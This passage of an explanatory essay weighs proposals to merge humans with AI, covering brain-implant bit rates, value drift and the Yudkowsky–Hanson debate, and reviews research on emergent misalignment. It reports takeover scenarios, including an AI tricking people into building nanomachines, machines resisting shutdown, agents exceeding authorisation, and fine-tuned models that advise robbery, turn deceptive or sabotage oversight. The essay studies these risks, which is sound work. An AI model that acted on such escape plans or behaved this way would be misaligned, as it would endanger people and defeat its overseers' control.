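The estimate covers only what people do deliberately. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals that keep us upright or help us recover when we trip, and that including them would give "a vastly higher bit rate". But he found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories.

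One old experiment seems to contradict the estimate of about 10 bits a second. A volunteer apparently memorised a pattern of 10,000 dots in two minutes, well enough to combine it with a second pattern seen on another day. That would be roughly 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt the result because such a striking claim should have led to many follow-up experiments, yet no supporting reports have appeared. They add that a tenfold error would hardly matter when the gap is a factor of many millions.

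Jiang raises the more basic doubt that the measurements, which all come from people using their ordinary bodies, can't rule out a faster stream of plans that never shows in behaviour. He thinks such a stream is unlikely to be thousands of times faster than behaviour, because the brain evolved to control muscles. Mammals' brains have grown several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet their main rhythms have hardly changed, possibly because muscles work at similar speeds in every mammal. This explanation is speculative, but it gives some reason to doubt that the brain plans far faster than the body acts.

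In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Matt Angle of the implant company Paradromics, which has an obvious interest in the question, accepts that human behaviour runs at somewhere between 10 and 50 bits a second. But he argues that a link needs much more detailed recordings to find those few bits. Similarly, a speed camera has to take a sharp photograph of a car to read the few characters on its number plate.

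Angle also thinks that the bit rate misses most of what people value. He imagines a game in which players throw a basketball into the left hoop when they see a cat and the right hoop when they see a dog. Each picture requires a one-bit decision. Someone who told a robot "left" or "right" would make the same decisions but miss the throwing, which is the fun of the game. This is a good reason to build better implants for paralysed people, but it doesn't show that an implant would let anyone think faster.

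The low rate is a bigger problem for Musk's plan than for Kurzweil's. Musk wants a faster channel between a person and an AI, which is useless if the person has nothing more to send, whereas Kurzweil wants to enlarge the person's thinking. Angle likewise suggests that if our minds limit our bodies, the best candidate for replacement may be "our thinking".

But if every decision still has to pass through the biological brain, Kurzweil's merged mind will be about as slow as an ordinary person. If decisions can bypass the brain, the mind will speed up, but the brain will take part in fewer of them. Suppose Clara makes decisions at 10 bits a second for her sixteen waking hours. That comes to 576,000 bits, roughly the information in a novel of 115,000 words. A machine part a million times faster would process as much in about 0.06 seconds.

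Competition would push people towards the bypass, much as it pushes Moravec's uploads to replace their human parts. Zheng and Meister expect that once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild the roads for machines that think at thousands of bits a second. People will then do well to stay off them, "just as snails should avoid the highways". A merged driver would also be too slow for these roads if its brain had to approve every turn.

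### What implants have achieved

Existing implants help people who have lost the ability to move, speak or see, which is a much more modest goal than merging with AI and often a more valuable one. Some read brain signals and turn them into text or commands, and others send signals into the nervous system.

| Type of implant | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the brain that decode imagined handwriting (2021) | Writing for people with paralysis | 90 characters a minute, or 1.5 bits a second |
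| Electrodes in the brain that decode attempted speech (2023) | Speech for people who can no longer talk clearly | Up to 62 words a minute |
| Electrodes in the eye that stimulate retinal ganglion cells | Sight for people whose light-sensitive cells have died | Recipients remained legally blind |

These results come from the studies that Zheng and Meister review. By their method for typing, 62 words a minute is about 5 bits a second, around half the rate of a fast typist. At that speed, reading from the brain is within a factor of two or three of ordinary speech. Angle says that implants inside the cortex can now match average typing and texting speeds, and Jiang reports that newer systems can also reconstruct some of the meaning of language that a person only hears or imagines.

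Further progress in this direction would bring patients up to normal human speed. That would be an enormous gain for someone who cannot talk, but would do little for someone who already can.

Writing information into the nervous system has gone worse than reading it out. The eye implants had to deliver raw images to a part of the nervous system that handles vast amounts of data, and Zheng and Meister say that the main companies behind them have gone out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes. They suggest that a computer could give a blind person the important information by describing the scene aloud. Angle agrees that this is probably more useful for now, but says that a description is a poor substitute for people who have lost their sight and want to see their children's faces again.

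Kurzweil's merger requires two-way communication with the neocortex, on the scale of the neocortex itself. Social Capital, an investment firm, compares human expression to a 1990s dial-up modem and notes that Neuralink went from wired implants in rodents to a wireless one in a person within five years. That is fast progress for a medical device, but an implant that moves a cursor adds no thinking capacity to the brain, and the intentions it carries out come entirely from the user.

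### How quickly the human share shrinks

Suppose nonetheless that the link works, and that Clara's machine part starts with as much computing power as her brain. If the machine part doubles every year while her brain stays the same, the biological share of her mind after *n* years is 1 / (1 + 2^*n*).

| Years after the link | Machine part (brain = 1) | Biological share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
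| 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 32 | 3% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0001%, or one millionth |

The exact rate hardly matters. If the machine part doubled only every two years, the brain's share would fall to one thousandth in twenty years instead of ten. Kurzweil's dates imply faster growth than the table shows. If the two parts were equal in 2035 and the machine part was a million times larger by 2045, it would have to double every six months. Because the extra layers run on distant computers, Clara could also rent a thousand times as much capacity at once and go from half human to a thousandth human in an afternoon.

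These are shares of computing power, which may be a poor measure of influence. The hypothalamus, one of the main sources of our drives on Byrnes's account, makes up well under 1 percent of the brain, but it helps set the goals that the whole cortex works toward. Kurzweil could say that the entire biological brain will play a similar role in the merged mind, setting its goals while doing very little of the thinking.

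This is the best case for merger, and the brain does show that a small part can direct a larger one, though only within limits. Our drives reward us for sweet food and sex, but we have used the cortex to invent artificial sweeteners and contraception, which provide the rewards without the calories or the children. The drives still matter enormously, but the much larger cortex works out how to satisfy them, sometimes in ways that defeat the purpose they evolved for.

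A machine part could do the same to Clara, with an advantage the cortex lacks, because the link can write to her brain. If the machine part's task is to keep her satisfied, the easiest method may be to stimulate the neurons that make her feel satisfied. To prevent that, somebody would have to design the machine part to pursue what she wanted *before* it changed her mind, which is harder to specify than her contentment.

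Clara's low speed of 10 bits a second need not be an obstacle. Jiang points out that a few words can convey a lot between people who share a language, a history and a situation, because the listener supplies the rest. Clara could direct a vast machine with an occasional sentence if it understood her and was willing to do what she meant. But engineers who knew how to build such a machine could also build a safe AI that wasn't connected to anyone's brain. So merging with a very powerful machine doesn't replace the task of giving an AI human values.

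### Whose goals the machine part has

The merged mind's values depend largely on whether the extra neocortex starts out blank. In Byrnes's theory, a cortex starts without useful knowledge and learns to serve whatever drives it is connected to. If engineers attached blank virtual layers to Clara's brain, and the layers learned only from her experience and drives, they would probably develop roughly the same goals as hers. The enlarged mind would then be the closest thing to an AI that reflects her values because it is her.

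Blank layers would also be nearly useless at first, and she could fill them only slowly. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in 10 bits a second day and night for a hundred years would learn less than 4 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Buyers would prefer layers already trained in law, medicine and Mandarin. A company would have chosen the training material and decided what behaviour to reward, and it would probably keep the ability to update the layers.

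Suppose Clara's layers come from the concert promoter whose machine learned to sell tickets. One evening she finds she would rather play a crowd-pleasing showpiece than the quiet sonata she had planned. Nothing about the thought shows where it came from. It feels like her own taste, and she can even give reasons for it. If the AI were separate, she could at least recognise that the suggestion came from it. Jiang observes that law and everyday life rely on people being able to recognise and confirm what they express as their own. A close merger would make this check much less reliable, because the machine could have shaped the judgement Clara uses to make it.

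Outsiders might also gain access to a merged mind. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that once people have software in their bodies and brains, governments will sometimes have a legitimate need to monitor it, and he recognised the potential for abuse. In one of the book's imaginary conversations, Charles Darwin asks what happens if a hacker alters the nanobots that protect people from other nanobots, and the character called Ray replies, "yes, well, we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" Kurzweil expected software security to become the decisive issue for a human–machine civilisation.

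### Why growing up is hard

Even a machine part with no goals, and no company or hacker controlling it, could change what Clara wants by upsetting the balance of her brain. Yudkowsky argued this in *Growing Up Is Hard* (2009), an essay on why nobody should expect to become a hundred times cleverer just by enlarging the brain. Each part of the brain evolved alongside other parts that worked in a certain way, so changing one part changes the conditions for all the rest.

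Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which is caused by a missing stretch of chromosome 7. People who have it often speak early and fluently but may never learn simple arithmetic. They are also extraordinarily sociable, and as children they lack the usual fear of strangers. He explains, following Terrence Deacon's book *The Symbolic Species*, that the back of their cortex is smaller than usual but the frontal part is not, so signals from the frontal part, including some social emotions, prevail more often. A shift in the brain's proportions, with nothing added, seems to be enough to change how a person feels about everybody they meet.

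One commenter suggested that the verbal talent might come from extra practice, but conceded that practice couldn't easily explain the missing fear. Deacon's account may be wrong in other ways, and a genetic condition that affects the brain from the start is not a close model of an implant in an adult. But the example still bears on Kurzweil's plan to enlarge the neocortex and leave the older parts of the brain as they are. If the relative size of brain parts affects which signals dominate, making the neocortex a million times larger would be a drastic change.

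Yudkowsky also mentions how little it takes to drive somebody mad. The leading explanations of psychosis involve slightly too much of one chemical messenger or too little of another. Evolution has tested the brain only under the conditions our ancestors met, so it may not be robust under others. Even if a first upgrade worked, a sixth might fail because the first five had used up the brain's capacity to adapt.

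He borrows a test from Bostrom for judging any proposed improvement. If a simple mutation could have produced it, and it had only advantages, why don't we have it already? If a drug improves memory by raising acetylcholine, for example, we should ask why the brain doesn't already produce more. The test is less of a problem for a cloud neocortex, since no mutation could have connected our ancestors to a data centre, but it still applies to the changes the brain would need to cope with that connection.

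Yudkowsky also fears a change that is harder to notice than madness, in which someone's goals shift little by little as their emotional balance changes, without their ever noticing. As a rough illustration, suppose each upgrade preserves 98 percent of what Clara cares about, and the loss is too small for her to feel. After 35 upgrades, about half of what she originally cared about would be gone (0.98^35 ≈ 0.49).

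A commenter objected that people's goals already shift like this without any upgrades. That is true, and few adults regret losing the priorities they had at five. But a child grows up along a route that evolution laid down, with the same inborn drives as everyone else, and usually becomes a recognisable human adult. Yudkowsky argues that no such route leads from an adult to something a million times larger. Somebody would have to design it, and he thinks this is about as hard as designing a new intelligent species, or harder, because the designer has to start from a brain that was never meant to be upgraded.

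Proposals to raise human intelligence by other means face the same difficulty. A commenter on *overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey of such proposals, says that nobody has an obvious way to make a mind, human or AI, much more intelligent while keeping its preferences. Yudkowsky still favours enhancement. He thinks a well-designed AI could do it safely by adjusting everything that depended on each change. However, the merger was supposed to make AI trustworthy, and this approach would need a trustworthy AI first.

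### Whether we would still be ourselves

In 1998 the computer scientist Bill Joy heard Kurzweil argue that people would become robots or fuse with them. The conversation haunted him, and in *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) asked how likely it was that, if we moved into our technology, we would "thereafter be ourselves or even human". He thought that life as a robot would probably bear no resemblance to human life as we know it.

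Joy was describing a gradual replacement that ends with the whole mind in a machine, so his question applies most directly to the last stage of Kurzweil's merger, when almost nothing biological is left. He gives little argument for his answer beyond his own experience. He had helped create widely used software and spent twenty years trying to make computers reliable, with less success than he wanted. His conclusion that engineers tend to overestimate their ability to design things is a fair warning to anyone who plans to redesign a mind.

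Kurzweil replies that a person is a pattern. The matter in our bodies is constantly replaced, like the water in a stream, while the pattern continues and slowly changes. When critics said that an upload would have to reproduce a brain's exact quantum state, he answered that his own quantum state had changed a great deal since he began the sentence. He wrote that this might make him a different person, but that a copy from a minute earlier would still pass a "Ray Kurzweil" Turing test. If small changes don't end a person's existence, a long series of them needn't do so either.

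This is a reasonable view of survival, and Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement gives it some support, but it leaves open what the pattern will end up valuing. A stream can keep its shape while all its water is replaced, but merger changes the shape too, by adding a million times what was there before. A Turing test wouldn't show what the merged mind values, because a machine part that knew Clara well could produce her side of any conversation whether or not it cared about what she used to care about.

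When Joy described his fears to the computer designer Danny Hillis, Hillis was not alarmed. He expected the merger to happen gradually and people to adapt to it. He had already said he would accept a silicon body if it let him live to 200. People probably would adapt, but they can adapt to losing a value as easily as to gaining an ability, and each new version of Clara would judge the change by the values she had left.

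Before merging with an AI, a person could list the things she cared about most, then later ask friends who had not merged to compare her with the list. They might spot a large change in the first few years. By the time her brain made up a thousandth of her mind, they would be relying on a much cleverer being to tell them honestly what it wanted.

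## Whether merging would prevent a separate AI

Even if the merger goes perfectly and Clara, the violinist, cares about exactly what she cared about before, the concert promoter can still buy a separate AI to sell tickets. Clara's good values won't stop that AI if it becomes powerful enough to push people aside.

Kurzweil's claim that AI will reflect our values "because it will be us" has to be true of every powerful AI, not only those inside people. That requires either that nobody builds a powerful separate AI or that merged people can restrain whoever does. Kurzweil explains why AI should spread into our bodies and brains, but the same software can run in a data centre. His timeline also puts separate AI before the merger.

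### How many people would have to take part

In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky sorts strategies for reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate:

- *Unanimous* strategies need everybody, because one person or a small group can ruin the result for all.
- *Majoritarian* strategies need most members of a large existing group, such as a country's voters or the governments in the United Nations.
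- *Local* strategies need one group with enough determination, talent and money to get a particular job done.

He considers unanimous strategies unworkable but thinks majoritarian ones sometimes succeed after decades of effort and some luck. He usually prefers local ones, because raising a hundred million dollars is hard but much easier than changing global politics.

Yudkowsky applied these categories to AI in general. Merger could fall into any of them, depending on how much harm one hostile AI can do:

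| What a hostile separate AI could do | What merger would have to achieve | Type of strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Limited damage, which a friendly majority can contain | Most of the powerful minds are merged people who cooperate | Majoritarian |
| Destroy humanity, unless a friendly mind gets ahead and stops it | One trustworthy merged group gets ahead of everyone else | Local |
| Destroy humanity, whatever anyone else has built | Nobody ever builds a separate AI | Unanimous |

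Kurzweil seems to have in mind a scenario in which companies sell brain links, most people buy them, and merged people outnumber the few hostile machines. Outnumbering them would not be enough if a single machine could cause a global catastrophe. Yudkowsky points out that people can't choose whether that is possible, any more than they can choose the speed of light.

In the last row, everyone has to hold back forever. Yudkowsky compares this to dealing cards from a deck, in which the ace of clubs eventually turns up. As an invented example, suppose fifty organisations could each build a dangerous AI, and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in any year. The chance that all fifty hold back is 0.99^50, or about 61 percent, for one year, and only 8 percent for five years. Cheaper computers would also let more organisations build one. Yudkowsky jokes about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by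 which the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

The local strategy requires only one group to merge. Yudkowsky wrote that he would be pleasantly surprised if enhanced people built a safe AI before anyone else built a dangerous one. Merger would be useful in that case, but it would lead to a safe separate AI rather than prevent a separate AI from being built. He also worried that enhanced people with bad intentions might be creative enough to build their own self-improving AI. Merger could therefore increase the number of people able to build a separate AI.

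### A rival with no brain to wait for

Merged people who wanted to restrain a separate AI would have to keep up with it. Yudkowsky notes that the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres a second, about two million times slower than light. He sees no physical barrier to a machine thinking a million times faster than a brain. Such a machine would do a year of human thinking in 31 seconds and more than 19,000 years of it in a week.

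A merged mind could use hardware as fast as a separate AI's, but unlike the AI, it would have to either wait for its slow biological brain or act without it.

One reply is that a fast mind still has to wait for slow hands and factories. Yudkowsky answers by asking the reader to imagine all of humanity shut in a box, able to affect the outside world only through robot arms that move a few thousandths of a millimetre a second. We would spend our time looking for the quickest way to build faster arms. In his example, an AI works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order. It then pays somebody to mix the vials that arrive, or tricks them into it. The mixture forms a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones, and the whole process takes about a week.

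AI programs can now predict the shapes of most proteins, and no such machine has followed, so a week looks far too short. Laboratory work takes time no matter how fast the planner thinks. But slow experiments delay merged people as well as a separate AI. They give merged people more time to notice an attack but don't make them better at stopping it.

A separate AI's second advantage is that it can be copied about as quickly as a file. Each new merged mind needs a willing person, an operation, and perhaps years for the brain and the machine to adapt to each other's signals. Starting from one copy, a separate AI that doubled its number every day and had enough computers to run them all would have more than 100 million copies in 27 days.

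Engineers could copy Clara's machine part just as quickly, but a copy that runs without Clara is a separate AI. It might know her habits, friends and passwords. A society in which everyone had merged would have hundreds of millions of powerful AIs, and copying any of them or cutting its link to its owner would create a separate AI.

Yudkowsky discusses a similar problem with AIs that choose never to improve beyond a fixed limit. They don't affect the outcome if they can neither defeat unlimited AIs nor stop people from building them. Merged people who let their brains approve every important decision have accepted such a limit, which makes them easier to trust but less able to stop an unlimited AI.

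### Kurzweil's concession and Hibbard's reply

Kurzweil concedes that "no purely technical strategy" can guard against a hostile AI, since a greater intelligence will always outwit a lesser one. He relies instead on open markets and widely shared values. This is another majoritarian strategy, because markets and values may well influence what most developers build but offer little protection against one project that ignores them.

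In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2005) rejected the concession, arguing that engineers can design a more intelligent machine "to not want to circumvent protective measures". A clever machine is dangerous to its guards only if it has a reason to escape them. Because some developers might refuse to build such machines, Hibbard proposed using AIs that comply with the rules to find and eliminate AIs that don't. He noted that Kurzweil wanted a similar approach for biotechnology and nanotechnology, where defences would have to develop faster than weapons.

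Hibbard also asked which of "us" the AI would be. He expected the wealthy and powerful to merge first, and everyone else later if the first group allowed it. Without regulation, he thought, people could come to differ more in intelligence than people and their pets do now, while keeping all their competitive instincts. He observed that "us" also build and control nuclear weapons, but nobody would leave those to an open market. Kurzweil himself had just argued in *The New York Times*, with Bill Joy, against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard wanted governments to regulate AI with at least as much care.

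Hibbard is right that Kurzweil's principle is too broad. But if engineers can build a machine that has no goal of escaping, they can make a separate AI safe, and nobody needs to merge with it for protection. If they can't, people will face the same hostile machine even after merging.

Hibbard's own attempt shows how hard the design would be. In 2001 he suggested that machines could learn to recognise human happiness from cues such as faces and voices, and that engineers could then use what they had learned to define what machines value. Yudkowsky objected that a powerful machine of this kind might fill the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called this contradictory, because the machine would be clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a picture from a person. He wrote that even simple networks can learn the difference.

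Even a machine that can tell the difference might ignore it, because it would pursue whatever its reward program counted as happiness. Hibbard's answer shows that engineers could correct this mistake once someone had pointed it out, but they would also have to correct the mistakes that nobody had thought of.

### Whether one project can pull ahead

Merged people and Hibbard's rule-abiding AIs could restrain a hostile machine only if it were not too far ahead of them. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed in their 2008 debate about whether a single machine was likely to get that far ahead.

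Hanson expected progress to spread because companies copy one another, trade and hire each other's staff. New technologies start out in many forms and then settle on common standards, so he thought AIs from different makers would exchange knowledge and skills. Many systems would then improve together, along with the economy. Yudkowsky thought that trading mental content between AIs of different designs would be harder than it sounds, and that an AI that could rewrite itself might not need to trade at all.

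In his chapter, Yudkowsky compares a self-improving AI to a chain reaction. If each improvement leads, on average, to 0.9994 further improvements, the series fades out after a total of about 1 / (1 − 0.9994), or roughly 1,700. If each leads to 1.0006 instead, the series can continue indefinitely. Two projects could therefore look almost identical shortly before one pulls far ahead. He imagines an AI that invents nanotechnology six hours before its nearest rival and uses the time to shut the rival down. His historical example is humans, who got only slightly ahead of chimpanzees and ended up with all the technology.

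How much a lead matters depends on the speed of growth as well as on its length. If abilities double at a steady rate, a leader is ahead by a factor of 2 raised to the lag divided by the doubling time:

| Time in which abilities double | Lead over rivals one month behind | Lead over rivals six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1.06 times | 1.4 times |
| One month | 2 times | 64 times |
| One week | 20 times | 67 million times |

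With yearly doubling, merged people whose technology is six months behind a hostile project's could probably contain it because they would have far more resources in total, but with weekly doubling they could do nothing. Hanson accepts fast growth, and expects an economy of uploads to double every month, but he relies on the lag staying short.

If Hanson is right, merged and unmerged minds advance together. Separate AIs still exist, but none is strong enough to take over, and laws and trade can restrain them much as they restrain companies. Hanson also suggested that rival projects buy shares in one another, so that the losers would profit from the winner's success. That would protect people whether or not they had merged. If Yudkowsky is right, the outcome depends on the one mind that gets ahead, and the number of people who have merged elsewhere matters little.

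By late 2026 several companies have AI of broadly similar ability, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. But Yudkowsky's prediction is about the period after AI can improve itself with little human help, and today's competition between companies is only weak evidence about that period.

### Merging as self-defence

Kurzweil looks forward to merger for its own sake, while Elon Musk presents it mainly as protection. Musk fears that people will otherwise be like house cats to much cleverer machines, and he hopes that a close enough link with AI would make it an extra layer of the self.

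Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, argued along similar lines in 2017. As Altman, in *The Merge*, put it, a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". He reasons that two species which both want to dominate the planet will come into conflict, so people and AI should become one team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise humanity may turn out to be a "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has nothing left to do.)

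People fight wars despite belonging to a single species, so joining one team would not be enough unless its members also cared about one another. The team would also have to include every powerful AI, since one that stayed outside could start the conflict Altman wants to avoid. He wrote that the merge needs worldwide coordination, which is slow, so at best it could include only a majority.

Altman also defined merging so broadly that the AI could remain separate. He said people might put electrodes in their brains or "just become really close friends with a chatbot". He believed the merge had already begun, with phones that direct what people do and social media feeds that determine how they feel.

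In *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) uses the same feeds as a warning. An algorithm designed to maximize clicks can do so by changing what its users want, because people with more extreme views are easier to predict. If this is a merge, it has changed the people's goals but not the machine's.

Russell accepts that brain links may be possible, but he objects to needing them. He suggests that if people have to undergo brain surgery merely to survive their own inventions, they have probably made a mistake earlier. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he explains that the mistake is to build machines that pursue a fixed objective specified by people. Nobody can specify the objective completely, and a capable machine will resist being switched off because that would prevent it from reaching its objective. He would rather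 build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to ask and to accept correction.

This is a strong objection to merger as a safety measure, because it deals with the dangerous machine directly. Musk could answer that Russell's plan has the same weakness as his own, since Russell can't make everyone change and one developer who keeps to the old method could still build a hostile AI. But replacing a design method in a few dozen companies should be much easier than operating on billions of people, and those companies would have to change their methods anyway before anyone could safely connect their products to a brain.

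According to Air Mail's *The View from Here*, Russell has argued since the 1990s that a fairly simple change of approach would get the most benefit from AI while reducing its risks. The essay *Humanity's Next Leap* instead argues that people will need an "accelerated fusion of man and machine" to keep their grasp on the world. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) reports Musk's claim that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1 percent of all intelligence on Earth. Merging would then protect people only if most of the other 99 percent belonged to merged minds.

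Altman now describes merging as gradual, writing in a 2025 post that "the merge happens slowly" (quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*). *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026) reports that OpenAI led an investment in Altman's brain-link company, Merge Labs, in January 2026. On 1 May he wrote that OpenAI wants to build tools that "augment and elevate people", and "not entities to replace them".

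Torres doubts this and predicts that the rich will merge while everyone else is left behind, but offers little evidence that the rich could keep the technology to themselves. Torres also counts students who let chatbots write their essays as partly merged, but those students depend on a separate AI that a company can change or withdraw at any time. A stronger reason for doubt, also in the article, is that OpenAI defines the general AI it hopes to create as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such systems would be separate AIs, and OpenAI would still be trying to build them even if Merge Labs succeeded completely.

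## AI trained on human writing: what it inherited

The most capable AI systems of late 2026 are separate AIs, built in a way that none of the three replies described in detail. Moravec came closest, because he expected machines to inherit human culture. Engineers trained neural networks to predict human writing, then used feedback and rewards to change their behavior.

### How engineers make a language model

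The first stage, *pre-training*, uses an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people. The network receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Training then makes the author's actual word more probable. Suppose the passage begins, "Clara's old teacher had died that morning, so when the audience called for an encore, she". Many continuations are grammatical, but a network that has learned something about grief will predict better than one that has learned only grammar.

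Pre-training produces a *base model*, which can continue almost any text but has no settled character. Engineers turn it into an assistant by *post-training*. They train it on examples of good answers, have people or other AI models rate its own answers, and make answers like the highly rated ones more likely. They also use reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as maths problems and programs.

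| Stage | What the network learns from | Human content |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Books, web pages, conversations | Knowledge, language and examples of nearly every human attitude |
| Examples and ratings | Answers that raters prefer | The raters' idea of a good assistant |
| Reinforcement learning on tasks | Whether the proof, program or action worked | Little beyond the choice of tasks |

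Most of what a model inherits from human writing comes from pre-training. Post-training draws on that inheritance but can also make the model less like it, especially when the reward depends only on success.

### Culture without genes

A language model fits Moravec's description of a descendant of our culture better than his robots do. In his account, the robots' values would come mostly from programmers and legislators, whereas a language model absorbs human attitudes along with everything else in its training text.

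AI trained on human writing also learns things that people rarely spell out. Someone who says "it's cold in here" may be asking you to close the window, and listeners constantly have to infer such meanings. *How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) notes that researchers had considered this skill a prerequisite for learning language, yet networks start without it and acquire it as they learn to produce language. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that the success of language models makes it more plausible that language itself encodes many human abstractions. People doubtless learn about objects, agents and causes partly without words, but a machine without that experience seems able to learn much of the same from text.

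On his website, the literary scholar Ted Underwood compares models trained on human writing to libraries and the printing press. He likes the linguist Christopher Manning's observation that people are not vastly more intelligent than bonobos, and he credits culture with much of what people have achieved. If he is right, a machine that inherits our culture inherits much of what makes us unusual.

Training on human writing is the strongest form of Moravec's inheritance so far. It weakens the third step of the case for alien AI, which holds that building an intelligent machine does not lead its builder to human values by accident. Companies collected text to make their models more capable, and the models gained detailed knowledge of human values as a by-product, without anyone having to write Frankena's list of good things in Python.

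But the same text records what people do in spite of their values. A model trained on it can write a widow a letter of condolence or a letter meant to swindle her. Like the concert promoter's machine, it can contain information on what people care about without acting on it. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed incidents in which their agents exceeded their authorisation, though the underlying models could presumably have explained why this was wrong.

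### The actress and the drunks

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares hold that learning to predict people does not make a machine like a person. They explain why in *Won’t LLMs be like the humans in the data they’re trained on?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (LLM stands for large language model.)

They imagine an excellent actress who learns to predict how each individual drunk in a bar will behave. She may become very good at acting drunk, but she doesn't get drunk herself. If she did, she would start to confuse drunk Alice with drunk Carol and her predictions would get worse, so anyone adjusting her brain to improve the predictions would steer it away from drunkenness.

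People sometimes predict another person's anger by feeling a little of it themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this works because human brains share the same basic structure, so one person can use their own brain as a template for another's. A language model starts out unlike any of the people it has to predict, so it can't use itself as a template. They conclude that its human-like behaviour is a mask, and that "what lies behind the mask is something unknown". They write that even if a company trained an AI only on the kindest things people have ever said, the kindness "wouldn't be real".

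Drunkenness suits their argument because it interferes with prediction, but kindness might not interfere. A network that really cared about people could perhaps predict a patient teacher just as well as one that didn't, so there is no obvious reason for training on prediction to create or remove the caring. The argument therefore shows that a good predictor need not be human-like, but not that it can't be.

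Post-training also changes the actress's job. She now plays one helpful character for months, rather than learning to play everyone in a bar, and engineers adjust her brain whenever she slips. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that someone could argue she would come to resemble the character, but they think the companies still have to make that case. Researchers can't yet read a model's goals directly, but they can train it further and see which other parts of its behaviour change.

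### From bad car advice to bank robbery

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* (trained a little further) OpenAI's model GPT-4o on a small set of computer programs with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, some of which advocated enslaving humans. Betley's team named this *emergent misalignment*.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested how general the effect was. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers to each. GPT-4o became broadly harmful after training on the wrong answers but not after training on the correct ones. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank,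 starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The team rewarded another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and it became more harmful in general. Its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. A reward is only a number and doesn't describe a persona, so the persona was presumably in the model already.

Wang and colleagues looked for it with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into simpler patterns called features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked out the ten that most strongly controlled the harmful behaviour. The strongest, which they named "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. When they added this feature to the activity of normal GPT-4o, the model gave harmful answers. When they subtracted it from a misaligned model, that model gave harmful answers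 less often.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found the same effect in four openly available models. They fine-tuned each one on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, then asked it eight open-ended questions thirty times each. Between 17 and 35 percent of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most one answer in 240 after training on good advice from the same field. In one model, boosting a single feature raised the rate to 62 percent.

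The researchers also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features, and they found recurring stories about villains and domination. The documents came from a public collection, used as a substitute because the models' developers have not published their training data. Fine-tuning a model on these documents did not reliably make it harmful, but a model did become harmful when it was fine-tuned on questions and answers that an AI had written from the same content. The difference apparently came from practice at answering like a villain, or from something about the AI's phrasing.

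These experiments partly support Moravec. People link bad car-maintenance advice to bank robbery through the idea of someone who doesn't care whether others get hurt, and the models seem to have learned that idea from our writing. A mind with no human content would have had little reason to generalise this way, because nothing about car maintenance itself connects the two.

AI trained on human writing inherited our villains as well as our heroes, and brief further training was enough to change which of them appeared. The change was as easy to reverse, as about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent in the model that had learned from insecure code. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that harmful fine-tuning may also leave a model with fewer and less distinct characters to play.

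A model that acts like a cartoonish villain is probably not the most worrying case, because anybody who talks to it will notice. Wang and colleagues also studied models that had learned to cheat on real programming tasks. These models scored zero on the main test of misalignment, but they had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### What models choose

A model's values might show more clearly in its choices than in its conversation. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time. The 500 outcomes ranged from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, because the order of the outcomes sometimes affects the answer.

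They then tested whether one consistent ranking could explain the choices. Their method gives each outcome *x* an average value μₓ and a spread σₓ, and predicts how often the model will choose *x* over *y*:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Φ is the standard bell-curve function, which turns the gap between the averages into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and each squared spread is 0.5, the gap divided by the combined spread is 1 / √1 = 1, and the model should choose *x* about 84 percent of the time.

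Larger models' choices fitted such rankings better. The researchers also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 percent. The rankings of different companies' models also became more alike as the models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from overlapping text.

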